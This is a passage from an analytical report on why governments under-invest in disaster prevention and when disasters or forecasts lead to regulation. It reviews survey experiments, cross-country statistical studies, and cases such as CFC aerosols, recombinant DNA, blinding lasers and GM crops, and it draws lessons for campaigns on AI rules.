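Votes for a president reflect many things besides disaster policy, so voters who do not reward prevention at the polls may still value it. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. A smaller survey in 2023, after attention to COVID-19 had faded, produced similar results.

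Gilens and colleagues then described to survey respondents governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster policy. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. Healy and Malhotra found almost the opposite. One possible explanation is that the survey told people what the governor had done, while real voters may never have heard of the spending. Preparedness cost the federal government less than a dollar a year for each American, and reporters are more likely to cover a rescue than a drainage project.

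The survey may also have overstated support for prevention, because it defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which invites people to assume that the money will work. To check real behaviour, Gilens and colleagues looked at state referendums that legislatures had put on general election ballots since 1990. Voters approved 75 per cent of all these referendums and nine of the 11 on disaster preparedness, or 82 per cent. With so few cases, one more defeat would have lowered the second figure to 73 per cent. The results do show that voters will sometimes pay for prevention when asked.

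*Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino 2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median person gave preparedness $48 million. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is less than half and set out to explain why people oppose preparedness. Gilens and colleagues read the same number as strong support, and they have the better case, because federal spending on relief from 1985 to 2010 was about thirty times spending on preparedness. An almost even split would be a very large shift toward preparedness.

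Legislators may underestimate public support for prevention. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed both groups and found that the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief, but legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness. According to Gilens and colleagues' account of the study, legislators also wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. Where legislators misjudge voters in this way, a campaign might achieve more by showing them what voters already think than by trying to persuade voters.

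Anderson and colleagues also found that information about past losses could raise support for preparedness even without a forecast of future losses. Campaigners on floods can use this finding more easily than campaigners on a risk that has never materialised.

### Doubts about whether prevention works

Voters could want prevention and still have good reason not to reward a politician who spends money on it. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model of elections in which rational voters re-elect politicians they know are spending too little on prevention. This result depends on voters being unable to tell whether a project is necessary or whether the politician behind it is honest.

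Suppose, for example, that 80 out of 100 politicians are honest and build a dam only where it is needed, which is one place in ten. The other 20 profit from construction contracts and always build. Voters will see 28 dams, 20 of them built by corrupt politicians. A voter who cannot tell whether a dam is needed should therefore think there is a 71 per cent chance that the politician who built it is corrupt. An honest politician who expects this reaction may decide not to build even where people need a dam. Relief arouses less suspicion because everyone can see that a disaster has happened.

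Something similar could happen with rules on AI. If voters cannot judge the danger, they may struggle to tell a necessary safety rule from one that large firms want because it burdens smaller rivals. Opponents of regulation have an incentive to encourage the suspicion that a rule serves large firms, and sometimes the suspicion will be correct.

In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (2023), Felix Hartmann tested voters' doubts about preparedness in southern Malawi, where floods are frequent. In the study, 810 villagers chose between pairs of imaginary candidates for parliament. The descriptions varied at random in, for example, whether a candidate had worked hard on a preparedness plan and whether the plan had limited flood damage. Villagers rewarded effort on relief more than effort on preparedness, but they valued a plan that had limited flood damage about as much as a candidate's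 donation of relief money to the village.

Hartmann concludes that voters want effective preparedness but expect politicians' efforts to fail. Corruption does not seem to be the reason, because candidates with clean records did not gain significantly more support from effort on preparedness. That result is evidence against the specific mechanism in Gailmard and Patty's model, but Hartmann's conclusion supports their broader point that voters may withhold a reward because they doubt the results. The villagers were also told whether each plan had worked, which voters seldom know in real elections.

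### Impatience, ignorance and distrust

People may be reluctant to pay for prevention because they are impatient, because they do not know how much good it does, or because they do not trust the government to deliver it. Experiments can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If people are impatient, support should fall when the benefits are delayed, even if people are sure of getting them. If they do not know how much good prevention does, support should rise once they learn the facts. If they distrust the government, support should depend on who makes the promise.

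In Jacobs and Matthews's *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), a nationally representative sample of Americans read about a reform of Social Security, the public pension system, that would impose costs immediately. The versions they read differed in when the benefits would arrive. Support fell as the benefits moved further into the future, but mainly among people who did not trust the government to use money wisely. People who did trust it showed no detectable preference for earlier benefits. The decline presumably reflects concern that politicians would have more time to cancel a later benefit, rather than impatience.

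Some impatience probably remains. Bechtel and Mannino found that people who described themselves as patient gave slightly more of the $100 million to preparedness and were more willing to build a flood dam. A campaign facing impatient voters should look for rules with early benefits. A law that requires AI companies to report accidents, for instance, might help people harmed by today's products and also reduce later risks.

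There is modest evidence that people undervalue preparedness because they don't know its benefits. Bechtel and Mannino told some people that more preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. When asked to divide a $100 million budget, those people gave preparedness about $50 million on average, compared with about $44 million among people who had not been told this. The effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats. Information about benefits therefore helps, but even this very favourable example had only a small effect, and AI campaigners have no comparable example.

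Personal experience did not have the same effect as this information. People who had lived through a disaster in the past ten years were no keener on preparedness than others, whether Bechtel and Mannino measured experience by people's own reports or by county records of damage and injuries. This counts against the view that a warning shot will teach the public a lasting lesson. Experience may change minds only temporarily. Healy and Malhotra cite polls from New Orleans after Katrina. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions were different, so the real decline was probably smaller than it looks.

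Distrust is the explanation with the strongest experimental support. *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015) summarises an experiment in which Americans considered a higher petrol tax to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the work than when Congress would. Among conservatives, replacing Congress with local governments doubled support. The tax and the repairs were the same in each case, so impatience or ignorance of the benefits can't easily explain the difference.

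A campaign facing distrustful voters should therefore consider who will enforce a rule as carefully as the size of the danger. Jacobs and Matthews found that putting the tax money into a dedicated trust fund also raised support, but that giving budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little. That second result gives campaigners reason to doubt that an independent expert agency would reassure people about AI. The comparison is imperfect, because these experiments concerned taxpayers' money, while the direct costs of an AI safety rule would fall mostly on companies. Voters might more readily support a rule that companies pay for, but they would still have to believe that the agency could control the companies.

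## Statistical studies of what disasters change

Living through a disaster does not seem to make people keener on preparedness, but politicians might still respond to one. A single case cannot show whether they do, because nobody knows what they would have done without the disaster. Researchers have therefore measured what followed many disasters, such as testimony, policy scores, bills and shifts in opinion. In these studies, disasters have a clearer effect on what politicians discuss than on what they enact.

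### What witnesses tell Congress

Much of the evidence in Birkland's study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents came from witnesses at congressional hearings. He recorded what they talked about, whether they discussed a particular disaster, and their "tone", meaning their attitude to existing policy. He could then test whether a disaster got more attention when it did more damage, had a wider scope, received more news coverage, brought more people into the debate or changed the tone. In lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, he explains that this model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes because there was more politics in earthquakes.

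According to Birkland's slides, witnesses who discussed a particular earthquake talked mostly about relief. When no particular earthquake was under discussion, the main subject was the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, which pays for research and promotes safer building. Hurricane witnesses talked mostly about relief whether or not they were discussing a particular hurricane. The usual summary of his comparison is less specific. It says that earthquakes lead to talk of mitigation (reducing damage in advance, for example with stronger buildings), while hurricanes lead to talk of relief. *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting* (Mowl 2005), a student paper for a course at MIT, puts it roughly this way.

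Birkland attributes the greater focus on mitigation for earthquakes than for hurricanes to the people already working on the problem, rather than to the earthquakes themselves. A broad and cohesive coalition of experts kept asking for earthquake mitigation even in years without an earthquake, and hurricanes had no equivalent coalition. This is encouraging for campaigners on a risk that has not materialised, because it suggests that organised experts can keep prevention on the agenda without a recent disaster.

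Other differences between earthquakes and hurricanes might explain the result. Hurricanes, for instance, come every year and with some warning, and they threaten different states. Committees also choose their witnesses, so testimony reflects what Congress wanted to hear about as well as what experts wanted to tell it. And holding a hearing does not mean that Congress will pass a law.

### Expanding and containing an issue

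*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that the event changed which issues dominated the agenda in most of the cases it examined. Groups then tried to expand the issue or contain it. A group that wants new rules will argue that the event could happen again elsewhere, which gives more people a reason to care. A group that likes the existing rules will try to limit concern, for example by calling the event a freak accident or a problem for technicians.

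A sudden event usually helps the side that wants change. According to Mowl's summary, more attention tends to produce more criticism of current policy, and the groups in charge have less time than usual to settle on a favourable account of what happened. Advocacy groups can also use the event to recruit members and organise protests.

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is Birkland's clearest example. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had been deadlocked for 14 years over an oil spill law, partly because its members disagreed about whether federal law should override stricter state liability laws. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 let states keep those laws and required new tankers to have double hulls. Birkland credits public outrage at the highly visible damage with ending the deadlock.

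Exxon and advocacy groups also fought over the cause. According to Mowl, Exxon first blamed ice floes, which would have made the spill nobody's fault. Advocacy groups replied that the company had negligently put an incompetent captain in charge of the ship. Exxon then blamed the captain and denied responsibility for his actions. Each account implies a different remedy. If ice was the cause, there may be little to fix, and if the captain was, the company can dismiss him. Only the accusation of corporate negligence leads naturally to new rules for the industry.

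The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 had less effect on Congress. Its harm was invisible, the technical failure was complicated, and people argued about its consequences in terms of probabilities. Politicians and campaigners had also already taken sides on nuclear power, so the accident gave opponents a rallying cry but did not break a deadlock. Stricter rules came instead from the nuclear regulator, which already had the power to impose them. A campaign may therefore gain more from an accident if an agency can act without a new law.

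### Eighty-five countries

Birkland studied a few kinds of disaster in one country. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covered 85 countries and found no general link between natural disasters and better policy on reducing disaster risk.

Nohrstedt and colleagues measured policy using scores from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 United Nations agreement. Participating governments graded their own progress on 22 goals, such as early warning and preparedness, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). The researchers subtracted each country's average score for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015, so a positive result meant the country had reported an improvement.

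They then asked whether countries that had suffered more in 2007–2011 improved more afterwards. Since a flood that shocks one country may be routine in another, they compared each country with its own past. If storms and other hazards killed twice as many people a year as the country's long-term average, for example, its score for deaths was 2. They calculated similar scores for the number of events, people affected and economic losses. They calculated the long-term averages from records of 10,976 events from 1970 to 2011, and repeated the analysis with baselines of 10, 20, 30 and 40 years in case the choice of period mattered.

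Nohrstedt and colleagues found little evidence that disasters drove reform. On average, they estimated that a country whose hazard score was one unit higher improved by 0.08 points less on the five-point scale. This difference is close to zero, and few of the individual estimates were statistically significant. The result held when they allowed for national income, the type of hazard and a country's initial policy score. Countries with similar experiences often diverged. Japan and Chile both suffered economic losses far above their 30-year averages, but Chile's policy score rose by 0.85 points and Japan's did not change.

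Japan's result also shows a weakness of the measure. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima nuclear accident, and Japan replaced its nuclear regulator the following year. The UN goals concern disaster policy in general, so scores on them could easily fail to reflect a reform like that. Averaging also hides large changes. A government that raised its score on one goal by two points and changed nothing else would raise its average across all 22 goals by only about 0.09.

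The scores are also self-assessments, usually by officials from the agencies responsible for the work. Nohrstedt and colleagues argue that these officials had little reason to exaggerate because the agreement was voluntary and nobody rewarded or punished countries for their scores. They checked the reports from Swaziland and Chile, which had claimed the most improvement, against published research. This helps show whether high scores were believable, but not whether low-scoring countries had carried out reforms they didn't report.

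The study is good evidence against the idea that worse disasters generally produce better prevention. It is much weaker evidence about any particular disaster, and it cannot show whether the policies made anyone safer. It also covers only national policy, although much disaster preparation is local.

### What cities did next

*Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by the same group, compared 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported taking in 2018 and 2019 to adapt to climate change. About 47 per cent of the measures addressed a type of disaster that had recently struck the city's region, such as flood defences after a flood. Another 17 per cent addressed a type that had not, and 16 per cent were general preparations such as evacuation plans. The rest had little to do with disasters.

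In a simple comparison, cities in regions with more disasters took more measures against the kinds of disaster they had just experienced and fewer against other kinds. After Nohrstedt and colleagues allowed for city size, the time since the last disaster and several features of national government, only the link with fewer measures against other kinds remained. Frequent disasters did not reliably lead cities to protect themselves against a repeat, and they seemed to draw effort away from dangers the cities had not experienced.

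If the same is true of technology, harm from one AI product could lead to rules about that product while leaving less time for the larger dangers that concern many campaigners. A warning shot would then be of little use to them unless it fairly closely resembled the catastrophe they expect.

The number of deaths generally made no difference to what cities did. Economic losses did, but mainly in countries with stable politics and governments that appointed people on merit. Nohrstedt and colleagues suggest that a costly disaster may mobilise powerful business interests, while victims' groups have fewer resources. Olson's theory would predict this, but the study did not measure who lobbied. Wealth is another possible explanation, because 227 of the 229 cities in the most stable countries were in high-income countries, which have more property to lose and more capable governments.

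Cities were more likely to act after recent disasters than after older ones, which suggests that the opportunity to act fades with time. This evidence is not conclusive, because cities did not report when they first adopted each measure, and some measures may have come before the disasters.

### Mass shootings and the party in power

A disaster can also produce the opposite of what campaigners want, as Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin showed in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020). The paper covers more than 20,000 gun bills in American state legislatures over 25 years. It compares states that had just had a mass shooting with states that had not, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. Nobody can predict which state will have the next mass shooting, so the comparison is closer to an experiment than most studies of disasters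 are.

In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the state where it happened introduced about 15 per cent more gun bills, or two or three extra bills in a typical state. Each death in a mass shooting had dozens of times as much effect on the number of bills as a death in an ordinary gun homicide.

The laws that passed after a shooting depended on which party controlled the legislature. The number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in states with Republican-controlled legislatures, while Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on the laws enacted under Democratic control. Both gun control campaigners and people who thought more citizens should carry guns had legislators' attention after a shooting, but the second group had the votes in Republican states.

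After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, Poliquin pointed out that national polls showed majority support for banning assault weapons, yet none of the 30 states with Republican-controlled legislatures had such a ban. Congress did pass a modest gun law a month later, so the pattern has exceptions. The way each side organises may also have changed since the period Luca and colleagues studied. Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that campaigners for stricter laws are now better informed and have specific policies ready when a shooting makes the news. Their opponents have organised too, and more than 400 cities and towns have adopted resolutions against enforcing new restrictions.

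An incident could therefore help the opponents of campaigners for AI regulation. After a cyberattack that used AI, for example, some legislators might want to restrict powerful models, while others might argue that the country needs more of them to defend itself, and the attack would not determine which group had a majority.

### How long opinion shifts last

The Deepwater Horizon accident shows how quickly opinion can move and then move back. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a leak that released about 5 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. In February, 63 per cent of Americans had favoured allowing more offshore drilling. Pew Research Center's *5 facts about the BP oil spill* reports that support had fallen to 54 per cent by May and 44 per cent by June. The leak was still going on, so new pictures of the damage appeared every week.

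By March 2011 support for drilling had recovered to 57 per cent (Pew Research Center 2011), so about two-thirds of the 19-point drop had disappeared within nine months of the June poll. A campaign that needed majority opposition to drilling would have had only a few months to act.

Lilley and Firestone (2013), in *The effect of the 2010 Gulf oil spill on public attitudes*, found a smaller change when they compared postal surveys from 2008 and 2010. Support for expanded drilling fell from 66 to 59 per cent. The fall was not statistically significant overall, but it was among people living near the coast. The two sets of surveys used different methods and dates, and a survey taken at the height of the leak will naturally show a larger change.

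The Fukushima accident changed opinion of nuclear power in many countries at once. WIN-Gallup International polled people in 47 countries in the weeks after the accident and found that 49 per cent favoured nuclear power, while 57 per cent said they had favoured it before. The second figure relies on people's memories, so the 8-point fall is approximate. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, which analysed a survey of more than 23,000 people in 41 countries, found that support fell more in countries closer to Japan and in those building new reactors. It also found that press freedom made no difference, which is surprising if the news media are what turns a distant accident into a focusing event.

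Some of the best evidence on how long the change lasted comes from a series of Swiss surveys by the research firm gfs-zürich, reported by Swissinfo. In 2011 respondents clearly agreed that the risks of nuclear energy were unacceptable, but by 2013 the researchers had concluded that the Fukushima accident had not produced a lasting change in attitudes. Swiss voters still confirmed the country's gradual exit from nuclear power in a 2017 referendum, four years after opinion appeared to have recovered.

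People who did turn against nuclear power after Fukushima may have done so more because they saw less benefit in it than out of fear. Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014) interviewed 561 Swiss people about 15 months before the accident and again about 20 months after it. Changes in how people saw the benefits of nuclear power explained most of the changes in their attitude. Perhaps the debate after the accident persuaded them that the country could manage without it. If opinion on AI works in a similar way, even a frightening accident will have less effect on people who find the technology useful.

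### Why turning points mislead

These results seem to conflict with the many famous disasters that led to new laws. Much of the apparent conflict comes from how disasters become famous. People remember thalidomide and the *Exxon Valdez* as turning points because laws followed, and historians of regulation have little reason to write about disasters that led to none.

Suppose that 100 of 200 places suffer a disaster, and that within two years 20 places in each group of 100 pass a safety law. The disasters made no difference, because the rate was 20 per cent in both groups. But someone who studies only the 20 places that had both a disaster and a law will see a law follow a disaster every time, and will probably find speeches in which legislators cite the disaster as their reason. To see that the disasters had no effect, they would also have to look at the 80 places that had a disaster but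 passed no law, and the 20 that passed a law without a disaster.

Policy scores rose in 63 of the 85 countries in the data, or about three-quarters, and improvement was just as likely in countries that had suffered less than usual from disasters. Someone who checked a country's score a few years after a terrible flood would therefore probably find an improvement, and might well credit the flood for it.

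Oil spills show the problem too. Deepwater Horizon released nearly 20 times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*. The government tightened its drilling rules, but Congress passed no safety law comparable to the Oil Pollution Act, which followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill. A theory of focusing events based on that earlier spill would have predicted such a law. One plausible reason for the difference is that Congress had 14 years of unfinished bills to work from in 1989, but two cases aren't enough to prove this.

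Large databases have their own selection problem. The one that Nohrstedt and colleagues used for both studies includes an event only if it killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or an appeal for international help. It therefore leaves out near misses and disasters that precautions prevented. This means the studies cannot show whether governments respond to an incident that frightens experts but hurts hardly anyone, which is the kind of warning that people worried about AI would most like to have.

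### When somebody can be blamed

Most of the statistical evidence concerns natural hazards, which differ from technological accidents in ways that matter to campaigners. No company causes an earthquake, and governments can easily show that they have acted by helping the victims, because almost nobody opposes relief. When a product causes the harm, the victims can demand compensation from the manufacturer and the public can demand rules for its industry. Campaigners then have an opponent to rally people against, but the manufacturer has money and lawyers and will offer its own account of the cause.

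The lack of a general link between disasters and policy may therefore not extend to technological accidents. Blame could make reform more likely by giving people someone to be angry with, or less likely by giving an industry a reason to fight. No study as large as the 85-country one has tested this for technological accidents. Prior organisation probably still matters, because its importance appears in Birkland's work on both earthquakes and oil spills. The party in power probably matters too, since the effect of mass shootings on law depended on who controlled the legislature, even though people can be blamed for shootings.

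Some technological accidents have no clear culprit. An oil slick has an obvious source and shows up clearly in photographs. An AI failure may be more like Three Mile Island, with a complicated technical cause and consequences that experts describe as probabilities. The developer, the business that deployed the system and the person who used it could each blame the others.

Companies that take some of the blame can also limit the damage to themselves. Mowl contrasts two American firms that Birkland and Nath studied. ValuJet, a budget airline, had ignored early safety warnings before one of its planes crashed in 1996. Its explanation convinced few people, the rest of the industry did not support it, and the company collapsed. Jack in the Box, a restaurant chain whose hamburgers had poisoned customers with *E. coli* in 1993, recalled its meat, paid medical bills and promised higher standards.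 It also put some of the blame on its supplier and on weak federal guidelines. The chain recovered, but a company that blames weak rules gives campaigners an argument for stronger ones. In 1994 the US Department of Agriculture banned the sale of raw ground beef contaminated with the strain that had poisoned the chain's customers.

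## Historical cases of regulation before and after harm

Governments have sometimes restricted a technology before it had visibly hurt anyone. No large dataset covers such decisions, so the evidence comes from individual histories. For each case, it helps to know who warned of the risk, who joined them, what they pointed to in the absence of victims, what opponents stood to lose, and what rule followed.

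### Aerosol sprays and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used to propel hairspray and deodorant, would damage the ozone layer, though nobody had yet observed any such damage. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains their reasoning. Nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the atmosphere. In the stratosphere they would release chlorine, and because chlorine is a catalyst, one atom could destroy a great many ozone molecules. More ultraviolet radiation would then reach the ground.

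The chemists soon had help from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes a press conference at which Molina and Rowland warned that a 10 per cent loss of ozone could cause 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. They called for a boycott and a ban. Although no one could identify the future patients, the public was already familiar with the disease.

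In November 1974, the NRDC petitioned for an immediate ban on CFC spray cans, according to *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). Spray cans were a good target because they accounted for over half of American CFC consumption (Federal Register, 1993) and people could give up a spray deodorant far more easily than a refrigerator.

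DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC production capacity, asked for a delay of two or three years while scientists settled the question. It warned that CFCs supported more than 200,000 jobs, but promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. Another opponent, a trade publication, suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents.

The companies that filled aerosol cans had much less to lose than the companies that made CFCs. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs, and other large brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. According to Johnson Wax, now called SC Johnson, its chief executive at the time said only that the hypothesis "may be possible". Other propellants were also cheaper. The Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 1977 that sprays without CFCs typically sold for 8 to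 19 cents less.

Regulators moved more slowly. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that Oregon banned CFC sprays in June 1975, but that the CPSC rejected the NRDC's request a month later for lack of evidence. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis but advised the government to wait. Federal agencies proposed a phase-out the next month anyway, and ordered it in March 1978.

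The rule was cheap, given how contested it was. The government expected the aerosol industry to lose between $169 million and $267 million a year for four years, and consumers to save between $58 million and $240 million a year. On those estimates, the net effect ranged from a cost of $209 million a year, or about a dollar for each American, to a gain of $71 million a year.

It is hard to say how much of the change came from the boycott. Andersen and colleagues write that almost every American company had switched before the ban, but figures in EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) suggest that they exaggerate. CFC releases from sprays fell 41 per cent, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, and late in that period companies knew that a ban was coming. Consumer pressure probably started the decline, but the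 ban was needed to complete it.

Most of Europe had the same science but continued to allow CFC aerosol sprays, so the hypothesis alone cannot explain the American ban. The United States also had an organised environmental movement, and the public had already heard about the ozone layer during the debate over supersonic airliners in the early 1970s. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* traces the start of political concern to that debate.

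### What the ozone hole added

Success in restricting CFC sprays weakened the campaign. Public interest faded after 1978, and new scientific reports lowered the predicted ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent. A 1980 proposal to restrict other uses of CFCs was not adopted, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. By the mid-1980s, growth in CFC use for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the reduction from sprays.

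In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been thinning severely every spring. They blamed CFCs before anyone had proved the connection. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger "even if it was not a scientific one", because the image of a hole drew attention that a declining trend could not have drawn.

DuPont endorsed international limits in September 1986. CFCs had become a low-profit commodity, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and would be harder for smaller rivals to make. But customers would not pay that price while CFCs were on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Dialogue Earth also argues that progress on alternatives made policy easier to adopt long before the treaty. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol.

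The ban on CFC aerosols is a better precedent for acting on a forecast than the Montreal Protocol, which people who want early rules on AI often cite. The protocol came after a frightening measurement of ozone loss, and the largest CFC producer expected to profit from the agreement.

### Recombinant DNA

Concern about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, came from the scientists doing the research. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments. They met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. Time's *Doomsday* recounts that they voted to keep the most worrying experiments on hold and to press the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set safety levels for the rest. They also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that would die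 outside the laboratory.

They thought this would reassure people. Instead, newspapers that had ignored the subject ran frightening headlines, and within two months Senator Edward Kennedy was holding hearings. The NIH issued guidelines in 1976, but these applied only to research at institutions that received its funding, so private companies did not have to follow them.

The dispute became a local one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a special laboratory for the work. Nobody had fallen ill, but thousands of people lived near the site, so opponents could point to specific local voters who might be harmed. Some Harvard biologists sided with the opponents. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council voted 5–4 in July 1976 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* adds that the council later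 extended it by three months.

The council also set up a board of seven residents, including a physician, a clerk and a nun who worked as a nurse. None had experience of biological research. According to Cambridge Day, they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. They unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules adapted from the NIH guidelines, and the council agreed in February 1977. Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reports that the mayor's last attempt at a complete ban failed at the same meeting. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the council's ordinance had the force of law for every laboratory in the city.

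Congress never passed a law regulating recombinant DNA research. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve federal bills between 1976 and 1979. The first aimed mainly to override local rules. Kennedy's bill was much more ambitious and would have created a national commission to license laboratories.

Opponents of regulation could point to people who would benefit in the future. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, listed crops that needed no fertiliser and an eventual cure for cancer as possible benefits, and noted that researchers had already put the rat insulin gene into bacteria. The insulin argument proved sound, as human insulin from modified bacteria was on sale by 1982.

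Biologists also lobbied hard. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) describes how they persuaded the governor of New York to veto a restrictive state bill in the summer of 1977. Kennedy put off action on his own bill that September, and it eventually died in a House committee, partly because two committee chairmen disliked each other.

New evidence also came from NIH scientists, who put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The mice rarely became infected. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1978 onwards. The experiment partly avoided the prevention paradox, because researchers could test the feared mechanism directly instead of waiting to see whether a disaster happened. It is much less clear whether anyone could run a comparable test for an AI catastrophe.

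Supporters of self-regulation regard Asilomar as a success, since the research resumed and no epidemic followed. For campaigners who wanted a law, it was closer to a defeat. Some scientists concluded that candour about risk had brought them years of trouble. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that Berg did not want to answer when asked whether he regretted speaking out.

### From blinding lasers to autonomous weapons

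Blinding lasers are a rare case of a weapon that governments banned before any army had used it widely. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together doctors, lawyers and weapons specialists to study it. Human Rights Watch publicised American development programmes in 1995. The United States had resisted a ban but changed its policy that September, and governments agreed to one in October. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) lists the ban among the five protocols of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that now has 128 member states.

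The ban on blinding laser weapons covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies can still use lasers to measure distance and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind people by accident, so military leaders gave up very little. Campaigners also didn't need a forecast or a model to explain the harm, because anyone can imagine being blinded.

Many of the same organisations have tried to repeat this success with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. A coalition of campaign groups started the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and governments began discussing the subject under the same convention the following year. The Red Cross uses the example of a fighter who drops his gun and surrenders. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* explains that the law protects him from that moment, but that recognising his surrender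 may require understanding a gesture in context.

The campaign against autonomous weapons is no longer purely about the future. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes an Amnesty International official as saying that these weapons are "no longer a hypothetical future threat". The three organisations behind that statement wanted governments to spend one year negotiating a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations when the treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026.

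About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, arguing that existing humanitarian law was enough. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Russia's objections to the procedure also led to some formal sessions being cancelled. Early on 21 November the delegates agreed to draft rules during 2027 and 2028 and to decide afterwards whether these would be binding.

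*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reports that the United Nations' head of disarmament called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because after more than a decade of debating whether to write rules, governments will now write some, but no army has agreed to give up anything.

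The consensus rule can't fully explain why regulating autonomous weapons has been so much harder than banning blinding lasers, because the same rule applied in 1995. Military value is a better explanation. Blinding lasers were a minor weapon that the United States could give up, whereas armies are already using AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East and expect to depend on them. Autonomous weapons are also a much broader category and harder to define. Some observers want willing countries to negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 treaty against landmines. That would avoid the veto, but the main military powers would probably stay out, and landmine campaigners could point to thousands of victims a year.

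### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) food caused fairly little controversy in Europe at first. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a tomato paste made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and low-priced, and it sold well. Within three years most large British chains were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

Opposition to GM food rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, partly because of a scandal over beef. In March 1996 the British government, after years of assurances that beef was safe, announced that mad cow disease had probably passed to humans. AI Impacts rates both the disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which scientists announced in 1997, as having low relevance to GM crops. But mad cow disease had harmed people, and this made official promises about any new food harder to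 believe.

The evidence that GM food was unsafe was weak. In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the work the next year and concluded that its design was flawed. By then the story had spread widely. This looks much like an availability cascade, although campaigners also had objections that feeding studies could not resolve, such as the power of seed companies over farmers.

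Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth concentrated on the supermarkets. The first GM crops mostly helped farmers control weeds and insects and offered shoppers almost nothing, so a supermarket that dropped GM ingredients lost little and could advertise the fact, much as Johnson Wax had done with CFCs. In June 1999 several governments said they would block new approvals, which created a de facto moratorium across the European Union (EU).

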